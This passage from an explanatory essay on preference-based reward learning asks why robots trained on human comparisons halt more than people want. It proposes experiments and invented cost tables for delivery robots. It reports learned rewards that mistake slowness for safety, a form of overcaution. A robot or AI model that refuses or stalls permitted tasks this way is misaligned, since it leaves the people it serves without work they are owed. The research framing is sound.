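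The slow robots in the clips were still moving, but training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, which for this reward model is not moving at all. The fault comes from the recordings, which contain too few fast, smooth passes and too few slow collisions, and not from the raters, who never asked for slowness. If slow robots had mostly got in people's way while fast ones passed smoothly, the same mistake would have produced a reckless robot.

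Removing speed from the reward model's inputs would test this explanation. In the reaching task, performance improved as Tien and colleagues removed more of the irrelevant inputs. But people care about a robot's speed, so removing that input could hide a real preference. In the feeding task, the misleading input was the position of the spoon, which the reward model needed. Penalising a policy for leaving familiar behaviour is not enough either. Tien and colleagues tried one such penalty, and performance got worse.

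A more direct check is to have people compare a clip of the trained robot halting with a clip of another robot passing quickly and smoothly. If people choose the quick pass but the reward model scores the halt higher, the learned reward is at fault. If people also choose the halt, the caution was already in their judgements or in the question they were asked. The researcher can separate these two by asking half of them which robot is safer and the other half which they would want on their street.

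### Whether labels carry an attitude to risk

The argument about risk-averse raters assumes that a robot can learn their attitude to risk from their labels. Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023) questioned this in *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They call an agent "risk-aligned" if its behavior matches its user's attitude to risk. They designed experiments in small grids to test for this, and applied them to the method of Christiano and colleagues.

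They concluded that the labels may contain no information about risk, because of how the method asks for preferences, and that the training algorithm does not explicitly account for risk either. Only an abstract without figures appears to be public, and no full study seems to have followed, so it is unclear whether their agents took more or less risk than the users did.

Comparisons of finished clips may not show how much risk a rater accepts. In an invented example, Anna would let a robot cross at up to a 5% risk of a bump, and Ben only at up to 0.5%. Both like a clean crossing best, then waiting, then a bump. If they compare finished clips and never make mistakes, they label every pair the same way, so the learner fits the same reward to both sets of labels. At a 2% risk, Anna would want the robot to cross and Ben would not, so the robot is wrong for one of them. If a robot trained on such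 labels halts too often, Ben's dislike of risk cannot be the reason, because Anna's labels would have produced the same robot.

To learn how Anna and Ben differ, the researcher would have to ask about gambles, for example by stating the odds or showing a hundred crossings at once. The training algorithm would then need a way to use the answers. Zhao, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues (2024) note in *RA-PbRL* that most existing methods focus on the average reward, and they propose a risk-aware alternative.

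A researcher can also measure raters' attitudes to risk separately. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) says the common methods resemble the questions used to train agents on preferences. Raters could answer standard questions about gambles before they label clips. If those who refuse the gambles also prefer slower robots, risk aversion probably affects the labels. A weak correlation would be harder to interpret, since someone who is careful with money may not be as careful about robots.

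### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict different results when a researcher changes one part of the process. The predictions in the table are inferences from the arguments. "Halts" refers only to halts that the people concerned would not want.

| Change | Raters fear rare harm | The question or clip tilts the labels | The fit creates the caution | No general bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
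| Replace people with neutral simulated raters | Fewer halts | Fewer halts | No change | Fewer halts in some tasks, more in others |
| Ask which behaviour people want, not which is safer | Little change | Fewer halts | Little change | Direction varies by task |
| Lengthen the clips | Fewer halts only if raters had been guessing the outcome | Fewer halts | Little change if paired clips stay equally long | Fewer halts where short clips hid delay, more where they hid harm |
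| Add a stop option to the pairs | Raters choose it even at very small risks, and the robot halts | Raters choose it mainly when asked about safety | Raters seldom choose it, but the robot halts anyway | Votes and halts vary by task |
| Add steps after the end of the task | Little change | Little change | Fewer early exits, or less lingering before the goal | Direction varies by task |

Knox and colleagues proposed adding steps after the end of an episode, but this repair would not correct a reward model that rewards slowness as if it were safety. A robot that still halts after the repair may therefore have a different fault in its learned reward.

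Offering raters the stop option would be especially informative because it would show both what they think of stopping and what the robot learns from their votes. No published study appears to have offered raters such an option and then counted how often the trained policy stopped.

To test whether rewording the question changes the answers, a researcher would need about 370 independent answers per group, ideally each from a different person. That many would give an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual significance level, a shift as large as the 10-point one in the van game of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. Doubts about the machine need a separate test, such as the introductory driving videos that Dandekar and colleagues used.

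More than one explanation may be true, so it is better to combine changes than to try them one at a time. Suppose a researcher trains four robots and counts their halts per 100 crossings. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Usual fit | Repaired fit |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from people | 30 | 25 |
| Labels from neutral simulated raters | 12 | 5 |

A fifth robot, trained directly on the true reward, also halts five times, so those halts are justified. Using human labels instead of simulated ones adds 18 halts with the usual fit and 20 with the repaired fit. Using the usual fit instead of the repaired one adds five halts with human labels and seven with simulated labels. Both the human labels and the usual fit cause unnecessary halts in this example, but better labels would prevent more of them than a better fit would.

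The comparison works only if the people and the program share the same goal, as they can in the van game because its payoffs are fixed. Nobody has a list of payoffs for a real pavement, and a researcher who writes one for the simulated raters may make them more or less cautious than the public.

### Comparing robots at equal risk

Extra halts may still be worth the delay, so a fair test compares progress at the same risk of collision. Suppose an old delivery robot takes 4 minutes per trip and has 8 collisions per 1,000 trips. A new one, trained on human comparisons, takes 5 minutes and has 2 collisions per 1,000 trips. Customers complain that the new robot is too slow.

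The researcher runs each robot at several speeds on the same routes, and counts failed trips as well as successful ones. A survey finds that people consider a collision as bad as 400 minutes of delay. The last column adds the travel time for 1,000 trips to the cost of the collisions. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Robot and speed | Minutes per trip | Collisions per 1,000 trips | Total cost in minutes |
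|---|---|---|---|
| Old, usual speed | 4.0 | 8 | 7,200 |
| Old, slowed down | 5.6 | 2 | 6,400 |
| New, sped up | 4.4 | 4 | 6,000 |
| New, usual speed | 5.0 | 2 | 5,800 |
| New, slowed down | 6.0 | 1 | 6,400 |

The new robot is slower than the old one was, but it makes more progress at the same risk. At 2 collisions per 1,000 trips, the new robot needs 5 minutes per trip and the old one needs 5.6.

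The new robot could still be too cautious. Speeding it up would save 600 minutes per 1,000 trips but cause two more collisions, which is worthwhile only if people consider a collision less bad than 300 minutes of delay. Slowing it down further would add 1,000 minutes of delay to prevent one collision. The usual speed is therefore the best of the three for anyone who considers a collision as bad as 300 to 1,000 minutes of delay. By the survey's figure of 400 minutes, the robot is not overcautious. If the figure had been 200 minutes, the complaints would have been justified.

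Measuring such risks takes many trips. In 100 trips, the new robot has an 82% chance of having no collisions and the old one has a 45% chance, so a short trial could easily make them look equally safe. Researchers can run more trips in simulation. They can also count near misses, which give them more events to compare, if they first check that near misses rise and fall with real collisions. Travel times and halts are much easier to record, but *CHOP* reports neither for its robot trials.

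People have to decide how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a given amount of harm. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) describes a driving study that compared the car's average speed with the speed each participant preferred. If someone prefers 25 metres per second and the car averages 22, it falls short by 12%. This comparison measures how timid the car is by that person's standard, provided that the researcher records whether the car was too slow or too fast. But a preferred speed doesn't show how much risk the person would accept to reach it, and a passenger's preference doesn't represent pedestrians' interests.

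The training labels are a poor source for this exchange rate, even when the raters are typical members of the public. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have. For example, a rater may teach a delivery robot to wait at every kerb, but complain as a customer when dinner arrives late. Researchers should therefore also ask the robot's customers and the pedestrians around it about delays and bumps they have experienced.
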